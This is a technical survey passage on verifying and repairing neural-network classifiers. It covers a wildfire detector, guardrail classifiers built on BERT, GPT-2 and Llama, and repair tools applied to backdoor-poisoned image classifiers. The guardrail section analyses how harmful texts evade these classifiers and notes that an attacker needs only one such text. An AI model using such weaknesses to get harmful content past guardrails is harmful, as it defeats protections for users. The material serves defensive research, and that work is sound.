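The second term lowers the score when the neighbour is bright, because a fire that has just started should be small. Suppose both background pixels are 0.1 and the fire adds $0.2s$ to each. The score is 0.3 at $s=1$, rises to 0.4 at $s=1.5$, and falls to 0.2 at $s=2$. The solver returns SAT, and any $s$ above 1.75 is a counterexample. The detector misses the fire at $s=2$ if $\tau=0.25$ but raises the alarm at every strength if $\tau=0.15$.

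Refaeli and colleagues ran one query for each of 2,011 backgrounds, each with its own fire pattern. They used $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which settled every query within five minutes on a single processor. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56.4%) and refuted it for 877 (43.6%).

The query behind the 44% refutation rate does not involve the threshold $\tau$, so a score that drops from 0.99 to 0.98 is a violation, just like one that drops from 0.99 to 0.01. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how large the drops were or how many took the score below $\tau$, so we can't tell how many of the 877 counterexamples are missed fires. Rounding may account for some of the counterexamples. The two scores are equal at $s=1$, so the property holds there with no margin, and an error in the last decimal place could change the verdict. The team mentions no tolerance for such errors.

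The proofs also cover less than the requirement. They compare the score only with its value at $s=1$, so a score that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6 passes. This simplification is sensible if the baseline fire triggers an alert, because a proof then guarantees that the same fire triggers one at any strength up to double. If the baseline fire doesn't trigger an alert, the property can hold even if the detector misses the fire at every strength.

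With only one input, testing is also a strong alternative to proof. Running this network at 1,000 evenly spaced strengths should take about a second, while the verifier takes nearly four minutes on average. Testing would find all but the narrowest dips in the score, which only a proof can rule out.

### Blur that could hide a fire

The second requirement directly concerns missed fires. From a long distance, a fire that has just started is smaller than one pixel. The sensor's optics spread the fire's energy over a 5-by-5-pixel patch, and manufacturing tolerances make this spread slightly different in each sensor. A network that detects a fire through one sensor might therefore miss the same fire through another.

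Four numbers determine how the fire appears: its position $(x,y)$ within the central pixel, a blur parameter $\sigma$, and its intensity $I$. The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function $\psi$ that converts the position and blur into 25 pixel values. For a background $b$, the requirement is

$$f\big(E_b(I\,\psi(x,y,\sigma))\big)\ge\tau$$

for all $x$ and $y$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, all $\sigma$ in a range $\Sigma$, and all $I$ from $I_0$ to $I_1$. The function $E_b$ inserts the patch into the middle of the later frame. The team chose $\tau$ to meet a limit on false alarms, which they measured on flight recordings without fires. They used random simulation to find $I_0$, the weakest intensity at which they considered detection satisfactory. The ranges of blur and intensity are confidential.

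The manufacturer's function $\psi$ contains nonlinear operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a separate blur network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it. They connected this network to the detector through a fixed layer that adds the background, forming a single network with four inputs. The verifier then searched for any permitted combination of the four inputs that brings the score below $\tau$.

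| | Stronger fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved (UNSAT) | 1,134 (56.4%) | 548 (27.3%) |
| Refuted (SAT) | 877 (43.6%) | 212 (10.5%) |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 (62.2%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a refutation | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Hardware per query | one CPU | one GPU |

Refaeli and colleagues report 1,698 blur queries, a subset of the backgrounds, in their description of the set-up, but 2,011 in their results section. The percentages above use 2,011 because the three counts add up to that figure.

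The reported average of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries is correct only if queries that timed out are counted as taking no time, but each of them ran to its four-hour limit. Including those hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours, and the total to roughly 6,200 hours of GPU time.

Proofs took more than two hours on average, while counterexamples took less than a minute. This suggests that the property may hold for many of the 1,251 backgrounds that timed out, and that the solver needed more time to prove it. But a counterexample that is hard to find would also cause a timeout, so these cases remain unresolved.

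Each of the 212 refutations is an instance of the named failure event, in which the detector misses a fire with a permitted position, blur and intensity against a real background. The verifier found such misses on at least one background in ten, although random simulation had suggested that the detector handled fires of intensity $I_0$ well enough.

Each proof holds only for a single recorded background with exactly those pixel values. It doesn't cover another hillside, or even the same hillside a moment later with different sensor noise, and an aircraft is very unlikely ever to record exactly the same pixels again. But if the 2,011 backgrounds are a fair sample of what the aircraft films, the results support an estimate that the detector catches every permitted fire on between 27% and 89% of backgrounds. The range is this wide because of the timeouts.

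The proofs also depend on the blur network, which nobody has verified. The team tested it on held-out examples, found errors below the sensor's noise floor, and concluded that they were negligible. But the queries don't include sensor noise, so the proofs don't show that the detector is unaffected by changes of that size. An engineer can check a counterexample by putting its four numbers into the manufacturer's own function and running the detector on the result, but no such check exists for a proof. Refaeli and colleagues list verification of the blur network as future work.

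They already use the counterexamples to find which background textures and fire patterns cause failures, and they choose new training data accordingly. They don't think verification is ready to become a standard part of development, partly because industrial networks are often larger than this one.

### Drawing a region around harmful text

A guardrail classifier screens a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, and a proof would need to show that it never lets a harmful text through. As with Redwood's injury classifier, nobody has a formula that is true of exactly the harmful texts. Proofs about image classifiers can instead cover small changes to an example, such as making it 1% brighter, but text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by 1%.

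Researchers can still convert a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and draw a region around it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) did this in *NLP Verification* for questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. They found that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences, a problem known as the embedding gap. Smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. The group got better results by collecting reworded versions of a sentence and enclosing their vectors in a box rotated to fit tightly.

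Kezins and colleagues drew their boxes at the other end of the network. Their classifiers are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer processes a text through many layers and produces a vector $x$ that summarises it. The last layer, called the classification head, turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

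The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues ran known harmful texts through each classifier, recorded each text's activation vector $x$, and enclosed these vectors in a box. The query is whether any point in the box scores $\tau$ or less.

### The worst corner of a box

Suppose that the box limits each coordinate to $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$. The function $\sigma$ increases with $z$, so the lowest score occurs where $z=w\cdot x+b$ is lowest. Each coordinate contributes its own term $w_ix_i$, and the box lets each coordinate vary independently, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. We take the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. For a vector of $d$ numbers, this gives

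$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i).$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})>\tau$, every point in the box scores above the threshold and the verdict is UNSAT. Otherwise, the corner that gives $z_{\min}$ is a counterexample and the verdict is SAT. This method needs no SMT solver or search. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the study, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and the box has $2^{4096}$ corners, but finding the worst corner takes a single pass through the coordinates.

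For a two-dimensional example, let $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0.5$ and $\tau=0.8$. Three known harmful texts have the activations $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$. Their values of $z$ are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so even the lowest score is $\sigma(2.5)\approx 0.92$, and the classifier flags all three. The smallest upright box around them is $1\le x_1\le 3$, $0\le x_2\le 2$. Its worst corner is $(1,2)$, where

$$z_{\min}=0.5+2\cdot 1-1\cdot 2=0.5,\qquad \sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62.$$

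The verdict is SAT even though the classifier flags every known text, because the worst corner is an empty part of the box.

The three activations lie on a diagonal line. Rotating the box to align with this line shrinks it to the segment between the first and last points. On this segment $z$ never falls below 2.5, so the verdict becomes UNSAT. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes for the same reason, using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. They rotate the weights too, so the calculation stays exact.

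### Every box returned SAT

Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then took 10,000 harmful examples from a dataset not used in training, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which contains hateful and harmless statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. They drew one box around all the activations from these examples. They also divided the activations into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

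They checked the boxes at two thresholds, both set using 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts. The "optimal" threshold best balances detections against false alarms. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test text.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test texts caught at this threshold | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
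| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmless test texts flagged at this threshold | 59 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Single box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A SAT verdict could be due to empty space in the box, as in the two-dimensional example. Kezins and colleagues reply that several of the known harmful texts already scored far below the thresholds, so the verdicts reflect real misclassifications. They print two examples that support this, a list of stereotypes about women followed by an irrelevant reply and a similar list about Chinese people.

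The reply shows that the classifiers miss harmful texts, but it also makes the single-box verdicts uninformative. The single box contains all 10,000 activations by construction, so one low-scoring text is enough to make the verdict SAT. Running the texts through the classifier would have revealed the same verdict without a box. For BERT and GPT-2 at the optimal threshold, the ordinary test had already shown 14 and 15 misses in 100. Llama caught all 100 harmful test texts, but this only bounds its miss rate at about 3%, and the larger set of 10,000 contained at least one miss.

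The reply is weaker for the clustered boxes because the clustering method can leave unusual activations outside every cluster, and Kezins and colleagues don't report whether the low-scoring texts were inside the boxes. A more informative test would remove every text that the classifier misses, redraw the boxes around the rest and check them again. An UNSAT verdict would then guarantee that the classifier misses nothing in the region, while a SAT verdict would indicate either a failure that testing had missed or a point that no text produces.

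Some of the "known harmful" texts may not be harmful. The dataset's labels depend on the kind of prompt GPT-3 received, and people rated only a subset of the texts. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that human raters judged 94.5% of the toxic examples to be hate speech. If the same rate applied to the 10,000 texts, about 550 of them would not be hate speech, and a low score for one of those might be correct.

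The boxes were sometimes a poor description of harm. Kezins and colleagues tested them by building boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checking where the activations of the 200 test texts fell. For GPT-2, the single box had a precision of 56%, so it contained at least 44 of the 100 harmless test texts. A classifier should give those texts low scores, so the solver would return SAT for this box even if the classifier made no mistakes.

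The box for Llama had the opposite problem, containing only 23% of the harmful test texts. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how widely the larger model's representations of harm are spread. The number of dimensions alone explains much of the low coverage. In any one direction, a new activation has a 2 in 9,901 chance of being more extreme than all 9,900 earlier ones. Over 4,096 independent directions, its chance of staying inside the box is about 44%. Over 768 directions, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, it is about 86%, close to the 83% that the team measured for GPT-2. Even if the solver had returned UNSAT for Llama's box, the guarantee would have covered less than a quarter of new harmful texts from the same dataset.

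The team reached these verdicts on three classifiers it had trained, and it did not test any commercial guardrails. The verdicts are not evidence for the broader theoretical claim that no finite set of guardrails suffices.

### A probability in place of a verdict

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the box with a probability distribution. They fitted a mixture of one or three Gaussians, which are bell curves in many dimensions, to the harmful activations. The classification head turns each Gaussian into an ordinary bell curve for $z$. The probability that an activation from the mixture scores above the threshold is then

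$$P=\sum_c \pi_c\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\mu_c}{s_c}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_c$ is the weight of component $c$, $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$ in that component, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The fraction inside it starts from $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, the value of $z$ at which the score equals $\tau$.

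At the optimal threshold, this probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the pessimistic threshold, it rose to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but Llama stayed at 80% because its two thresholds are the same.

These figures, which Kezins and colleagues call probabilistic certificates, are estimates whose accuracy depends on how well the Gaussians fit. BERT's coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.13, yet one of the 10,000 harmful texts scores 0.070. Its coverage of 55% at the optimal threshold is also hard to reconcile with the test, in which it caught 86 of 100 harmful texts. For Llama, the team had too few texts to estimate how the coordinates vary together, so it treated the coordinates as uncorrelated within each component. The resulting coverage of 80% is well below the classifier's perfect result in the test.

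Since $z$ is a single number for each text, the team could have made a simpler estimate without this modelling by counting the share of the 10,000 texts that scored above the threshold.

### Why the proof covers only the last layer

Verifiers can't yet compute useful bounds on the outputs of a large transformer. Its attention layers multiply variables by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by constants. Verifiers usually replace each product of variables with linear bounds. For instance, if $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, 0 and $q+k-1$ are valid lower bounds on $qk$. At $q=k=0.5$, both bounds equal 0, although the product is 0.25. Over many layers, errors like this accumulate until the bounds are too loose to exclude the failure.

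Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds by combining the two linear expressions. The larger of two numbers $a$ and $c$ equals $a+\max(0,c-a)$, so a ReLU can represent the combination, and existing methods for bounding ReLUs then apply. This improved precision on most of their 1,400 test queries. Their ten models were all small transformers, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT, and they say transformer verification is at a very early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates certified bounds through the layers of models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but only for neighbourhoods of single inputs, which are far smaller than a region containing all harmful texts.

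Kezins and colleagues avoid these problems by checking only the head, and all their training and verification took about four GPU-hours. But most of the recognition of harm happens in the layers below the head, which the proof does not cover. Checking only the head also limits the practical value of an UNSAT verdict. To find out whether a new text falls inside a certified box, an operator has to run it through the transformer, and getting the head's score then takes almost no extra computation. The operator therefore can't use the certificate to identify in advance which texts the classifier will catch.

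### Points that match no text

A language model accepts only finitely many texts up to its maximum length, so only finitely many of the infinitely many points in a box are activations of real texts. The worst corner is therefore very unlikely to be such an activation.

Kezins and colleagues give a different reason why they can't supply the text behind a counterexample. They argue that the vector compresses the whole text, which makes it "fundamentally impossible" to turn back into words. That claim is too strong for vectors that come from real texts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard decoder-only model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, different texts almost surely produce different final vectors. Each of these vectors therefore determines its text, which someone could in principle recover by trying every possible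 text.

There is no known efficient way to recover the text from the final vector alone. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position in the text, and so does the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). The theorem also doesn't cover BERT, which has a different design. An arbitrary corner of a box probably has no corresponding text to recover, which is a more basic obstacle.

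The region around that corner could still be dangerous, because every point between the corner and the plane where the score equals $\tau$ is a failure, and the activation of a real harmful text might lie in that part of the box. An attacker needs only one such text. Finding out whether one exists requires searching through texts, as red teams already do.

### What a refutation means in each study

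The two studies define their input regions differently, which affects how useful a counterexample is. The blur query defines its region by physical quantities, so every point in it gives an image. An engineer can generate the image, run the detector on it and decide whether the fire is realistic. A counterexample to monotonicity also gives an image, though the drop in score might not cause a missed fire. In the guardrail study, nobody had a set of quantities that describe harmful text, so the team built the region from examples, and nearly all of its points correspond to no text.

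For the wildfire detector, the refutations of the blur requirement are more useful than the proofs. One confirmed counterexample shows the detector can miss a fire it should catch, whereas a proof covers only one background and relies on the unverified blur network.

For the guardrail classifiers, an UNSAT verdict would have been more valuable than a SAT verdict, because it would have ruled out the failure for every real text whose activation falls inside the box, however much of the box was empty. A SAT verdict doesn't show that any real text causes the failure. The evidence that the classifiers miss harmful texts came from running them on the 10,000 examples.

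## When a failure can be repaired

When a solver returns SAT, the engineer has a failing input but still needs to fix the classifier. Retraining with that input added to the training data may help, but the same query could still return SAT. Repair means searching for new parameters (weights, constants and thresholds) that make the query return UNSAT while changing the classifier's other behaviour as little as possible.

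### A definition with a loophole

Let $f_\theta$ be the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and let $\Theta$ be the set of parameter values that the engineer is willing to consider. The failure is repairable within $\Theta$ if

$$\exists\theta'\in\Theta\ \ \forall x\in D:\ \neg\mathrm{Bad}(x,f_{\theta'}(x)).$$

This means that some permitted choice of parameters gives a classifier that never produces the failure in the input region $D$.

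On its own, this condition is easy to meet. The triage classifier's score never falls below $-0.3$, so if we lower its threshold to $-0.3$, it admits everyone and never sends a critically ill patient home. In a network with several labels, we can raise the constant added to the safe label's score until that label always scores highest. This works on any bounded region in which one label is acceptable everywhere.

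A useful definition must therefore also require the new classifier to stay close to the old one. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, combine the two requirements in one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ J(\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta',x)\ge 0\ \text{ for all }x\in D.$$

Here $g(\theta',x) \ge 0$ if and only if the output for $x$ is acceptable. The function $J$ is the quantity to minimize, such as the distance between the old and new parameters or the error on the training data. No improvement in $J$ can compensate for a single violation, just as no reward offsets a catastrophe in Christiano's model.

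### Repairing the triage network

The triage classifier computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-0.5x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-0.5),\qquad s=h_1-wh_2$$

with $w=0.6$, and admits the patient if $s\ge 0.2$. It sends home some patients whose oxygen deficit $x_1$ is at least 0.8, because a high heart-rate excess $x_2$ lowers the score. The weight $w$ is an obvious parameter to change.

Suppose the solver returns the counterexample $(0.8,\,0.9)$. There $h_1=0.35$ and $h_2=0.4$, so the score is $0.35-0.4w$, and the classifier admits this patient if $w\le 0.375$. But with $w=0.375$, the patient at $(0.8,\,1)$ has a score of $0.3-0.5\times 0.375=0.1125$ and still goes home. Setting $w=0.375$ is a pointwise repair, which guarantees the right label on a finite list of inputs.

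A region-wise repair guarantees the required output on every input in the region. In this network, the score rises with $x_1$ and falls as $x_2$ rises, so the lowest score in the region is always at $(0.8,\,1)$. The score there is $0.3-0.5w$, which meets the threshold of 0.2 when $w\le 0.2$. With $w=0.2$, the solver returns UNSAT, but the patient at $(0.8,\,1)$ is exactly on the threshold. Lowering $w$ to 0.18 keeps every score in the region at 0.21 or above, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

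Lowering $w$ can only raise scores, so the repair creates no new cases of a patient wrongly sent home, but it does admit more people. With $w=0.2$, the label changes from "home" to "admit" on 5% of the square of possible inputs. The failures make up 1.8% of the square, and the other 3.2% represents patients with fast heart rates and an oxygen deficit below 0.8, whom the rule doesn't cover.

Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 also removes the failure, because the lowest score in the region was originally 0. But the healthy patient at $(0,\,0)$ scores 0 too, so the classifier now admits them.

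| Change to the triage network | Largest change to one parameter | Share of the input square relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight on $h_2$ from 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Raise the weight on $h_1$ from 1 to 1.25 and lower the weight on $h_2$ to 0.35 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0 | 0.2 | 26% |
| Lower the threshold to $-0.3$, which admits everyone | 0.5 | 52.5% |

In the first three rows, the repairs that alter the parameters least change the most labels. Distance between parameters is easy to compute, but the hospital cares about how many patients get a different decision. Even the share of the square is a crude measure, because real patients are not spread evenly over it. Counting changed decisions on past patient records would be better.

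Repairing one failure may leave others. With $w=0.2$, the network still violates monotonicity at $x_1=0.3$, where it admits the patient with $x_2=0$ and sends home the one with $x_2=0.4$, because the second unit is inactive for both. The repair also changes the classifier, so the engineer has to verify again every property that the old one satisfied.

### Why repair is harder than verification

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), by Cohen and Stricman, gives the whole repair problem to an SMT solver. This is much harder than verification, for two reasons.

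The first difficulty is logical, because a solver must determine whether there are parameters that work for all inputs. Negating a verification query turns it into a search for a single input, but negating a repair query only swaps the order of "there are" and "for all". Even checking a proposed repair requires solving a full verification problem. Cohen and Stricman classify repair as $\Sigma_2$-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

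The second difficulty comes from the arithmetic. Verification treats the weights as constants, but if both weights and inputs are unknown, the formula contains products such as $w\cdot x_2$, which linear arithmetic does not allow. A standard method for such formulas can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables $n$, roughly as $2^{2^n}$. Cohen and Stricman tried eliminating the "for all" quantifier from the formula beforehand, but the available tools could not do this even for their small networks.

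They therefore let the solver change only a few weights and look for a solution that keeps the boundaries between labels similar to the original ones. Their method can produce correct networks with up to a few hundred parameters, whereas an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has about 13,000.

### Repairing a list of inputs

Both difficulties become smaller if the repair has to work only on a fixed list of inputs. For the patient at $(0.8,\,0.9)$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are fixed at 0.35 and 0.4, so the score is linear in the output weights. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) generalise this observation in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*. They choose one layer to change and compute the values that reach it from each listed input. The unknowns are then the changes to that layer's weights, and an ordinary verifier can determine whether changes of at most $\delta$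 correct every input on the list. Here, SAT means that such a repair exists, and the satisfying assignment contains the new weights. Repeating the query for different values of $\delta$ gives the smallest sufficient change, up to a small tolerance.

Each additional input requires another copy of the later layers, so the query soon becomes large. If the method changes only the output layer and measures a repair by its largest weight change, no ReLUs remain and the problem becomes a linear program. A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones. At $(0.8,\,0.9)$, with both output weights free to change by up to $\delta$, the condition is

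$$0.35(1+\delta)-0.4(0.6-\delta)\ge 0.2,$$

which gives $\delta=0.12$.

Goldberger and colleagues tested such minimal changes on watermarks, which are secret images that a network's owner trains it to label strangely so they can prove ownership later. Changing a watermark's label is mathematically the same task as correcting an error. Their network recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and had 100 watermarks.

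When the largest weight change was minimised, altering the label of one watermark reduced average accuracy to 87%, and altering five reduced it to 59%. When the sum of all weight changes was minimised, average accuracy was 94% for one watermark and 86% for five, but in the worst case with a single watermark it fell to 56%. Altering all 100 labels left an accuracy of about 5%, worse than random guessing among ten digits. An ordinary error may be easier to correct, since the owner had trained the network to remember the watermarks. Still, some of these changes ruined the classifier even though each was provably the smallest possible by the measure used.

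In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) look for weights to change that contribute more to the network's values on failing inputs than on correctly labelled ones. The solver Z3 then finds small changes to these weights that correct the failing inputs while keeping the others correctly labelled. In one of their examples, a unit receives $5+2.75(-1.5+\delta)$ and has to become inactive, so this sum must be at most zero, and a change of $\delta=-0.4$ is enough.

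For full-size networks, they produce a separate "expert" for each label and then combine them. When repairing the last layer, they gave the solver only five weights and five failing inputs for each expert, along with at least five correctly labelled inputs. Larger numbers often led to UNSAT, which here means the solver found no suitable weights.

One of their test networks was a digit classifier that an attacker had poisoned so that a white square in the corner made it read any digit as 7. The repair raised its accuracy on images with the square from 10.4% to 55.9%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by 3.1 percentage points. On a poisoned classifier of colour photographs, the gain was only 3.8 points. The repaired digit classifier still mislabelled almost half of the images with the square because the solver's guarantee covers only the inputs it received. The solver doesn't check the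 combined experts, so the guarantee may not hold for the final classifier even on those inputs.

Changing a weight in an earlier layer is harder because it can affect both a unit's output and whether the unit is active. If we raise the constant in the second triage unit from 0.5 to 0.8, the unit outputs less when it is active, and it also becomes inactive for patients with $x_2$ between 0.5 and 0.8. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps its old weights and determines which units are active. The repair changes only the weights of the other copy, which computes the values.

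In the triage network, the second unit then outputs $x_2-c$ whenever $x_2>0.5$, whatever the new constant $c$ is. The score at $(0.8,\,1)$ is $0.3-0.6(1-c)$, which is linear in $c$ and reaches 0.2 at $c\approx 0.83$. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the output is always linear in the changes to any one layer of the second copy. A linear program can therefore find the smallest repair of that layer, or prove that none exists. However, the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its score can be discontinuous. With $c=0.83$, the score jumps up by about 0.2 as $x_2$ passes 0.5.

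The same construction can repair a whole region of inputs. The first copy never changes, so the region always splits into the same pieces. The score is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. For the triage network, the pieces are two rectangles that meet at $x_2=0.5$, and correcting the scores at their corners corrects the score of every patient in the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur can find the pieces quickly for one- and two-dimensional regions, such as all the images on the line from a clear photograph to a foggy version of it, but not for a region of patients described by ten vital signs.

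### Find a counterexample, repair, verify again

For larger regions, engineers can alternate between a verifier and a pointwise repair:

1. Verify the classifier. If the verdict is UNSAT, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to a list.
3. Find the best parameters that are correct on every input in the list, and return to step 1.

On the triage network, this takes two rounds. The verifier first returns $(0.8,\,0.9)$, and we lower $w$ to 0.375. It then returns $(0.8,\,1)$, and we lower $w$ to 0.2. The next check returns UNSAT.

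Boetius and colleagues prove that whenever the loop stops, its result is the best repair for the whole region. Each round solves an easier problem, because the parameters have to satisfy the requirement only on the list. If the best solution to the easier problem also satisfies the requirement everywhere else in the region, it is the best solution to the full problem too. With large networks, step 3 usually finds parameters that are better only than others nearby, and the result is then optimal only in that sense.

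The loop may never stop. Goldberger and colleagues ran it on an ACAS Xu network in which earlier verification had found a fault. The verifier was still running after three corrections, and they gave up after several days. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests the fault was not confined to a small part of the region.

Boetius and colleagues determined when the loop is certain to stop, assuming at first that the verifier always returns the worst counterexample:

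| Classifier and region | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, box | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | No |

The proof for linear models again uses the fact that the worst counterexample is always at one of the region's finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list, the repaired model is correct there, so the verifier can't return it again. In a neural network, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the parameters change. For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues construct a network whose counterexamples diverge to infinity.

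Most verifiers return the first counterexample they find, which need not be the worst. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may then run forever, even on a linear model with one parameter. The same can happen with the triage network. Suppose that after $(0.8,\,0.9)$ the verifier returns $x_2=0.925$, then $0.9375$, and so on, moving halfway towards 0.95 each time. Each of these is a valid counterexample and leads to a slightly lower $w$. But $w$ never falls below 0.277, so the patient at $x_2=1$ never gets the right label.

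This did not cause trouble in their experiments, which included 50 repairs of a digit classifier and 34 of ACAS Xu networks. Searching for the worst counterexample often took fewer rounds, but each search took so long that stopping at the first one was usually faster overall. On the digit classifier, it was faster still to start with a search that can find counterexamples but can't prove their absence, and to switch to the verifier only when that search found nothing more.

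### Changing the features and keeping the decision

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the loop with a different way of correcting each counterexample. Its tool, ProRepair, keeps the last layers fixed and changes the earlier ones. Most previous methods with guarantees change the last few layers, where the effect on the output is easiest to calculate. But those layers decide the label of every input, so changing them can affect inputs unrelated to the failure.

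The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layers turn the features into scores. The preimage of a correct output is the set of features that the last layers turn into that output. Computing the whole preimage is usually infeasible, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it, close to the features of the failing input.

The triage network has two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its fixed last layer gives the label "admit" when the score $h_1-0.6h_2$ is at least 0.2. The patient at $(0.8,\,1)$ has the features $(0.3,\,0.5)$. ProRepair would start with a box that extends, say, 0.1 in each direction from these features. The lowest score in that box is $0.2-0.6\times 0.6=-0.16$, which is too low, so ProRepair moves the centre to the most promising corner, $(0.4,\,0.4)$. The lowest score in the new box is 0. The next two boxes, centred at $(0.5,\,0.3)$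 and $(0.6,\,0.2)$, have lowest scores of 0.16 and 0.32, so every point in the last box gets the label "admit".

ProRepair then adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent, which moves the patient's features towards the centre of the box. Once they are within 0.1 of the centre, the label is certain to be correct. When the last layers contain ReLUs, ProRepair can't compute the lowest score exactly, so it uses linear bounds like those in $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN.

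To test pointwise repair, Ma and colleagues gave several tools 50 images with an attacker's trigger, then measured accuracy on ordinary images and the share of other images with the trigger that were labelled correctly. The table compares ProRepair with PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, and APRNN, a 2023 successor to PRDNN that produces ordinary networks. All three corrected all 50 images in both cases.

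| | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: other triggered images correct | Traffic signs: accuracy | Traffic signs: other triggered images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6% | 12.1% | 97.6% | 1.2% |
| ProRepair | 90.5% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| PRDNN | 92.4% | 36.6% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| APRNN | 92.9% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 11.8% |

These are two of 24 comparisons, one among the older tools' best results and one among their worst. On the photographs, PRDNN and APRNN preserved accuracy slightly better than ProRepair. On the traffic signs, they destroyed the classifier's accuracy, even though PRDNN guarantees the smallest possible change to the layer it repairs. ProRepair did much better there without such a guarantee. Ma and colleagues ran the competing tools themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

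REASSURE, an older tool at the opposite extreme, adds a separate patch for each failing input, so repairing a digit classifier left its accuracy unchanged at 96.29%. But the patches hardly helped with similar inputs, raising accuracy on other distorted digits only from 75.3% to 75.4%.

### Splitting the region

For region-wise repair, ProRepair runs the following loop:

1. Compute linear bounds on the network's outputs over the region. If they exclude the failure, the proof is complete.
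2. If they do not, find the point at which the bounds are worst and run the network on it. If the network fails there, repair that point.
3. Compute the bounds again for the repaired network. If they still don't exclude the failure, split the region in two.
4. Repeat for each part until the tool has proved them all, or until there are more than 10,000 parts.

Splitting a region tightens the bounds, which makes the proof easier and lets the tool find counterexamples that loose bounds had hidden. To decide where to split, ProRepair multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the linear bounds. For the original triage network, the lower bound on the score is $x_1-0.8x_2$. The range of $x_1$ has width 0.2 and that of $x_2$ has width 1, so the products are 0.2 and 0.8. ProRepair would therefore split the range of $x_2$ at its midpoint, 0.5, where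 the second unit switches between active and inactive.

Ma and colleagues prove that ProRepair returns a network only if that network satisfies the requirement on the whole region. Their main test used 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate the rule against giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The linear bounds were sometimes too loose for such a wide region, so ProRepair also occasionally called a complete verifier. It repaired all 36 networks, taking 1 to 21 seconds for each and dividing the region into 22 to 445 parts. APRNN repaired eight, although Ma and colleagues had already divided the region into more than 500 parts for it. When ProRepair chose its splits by width alone, it repaired 34.

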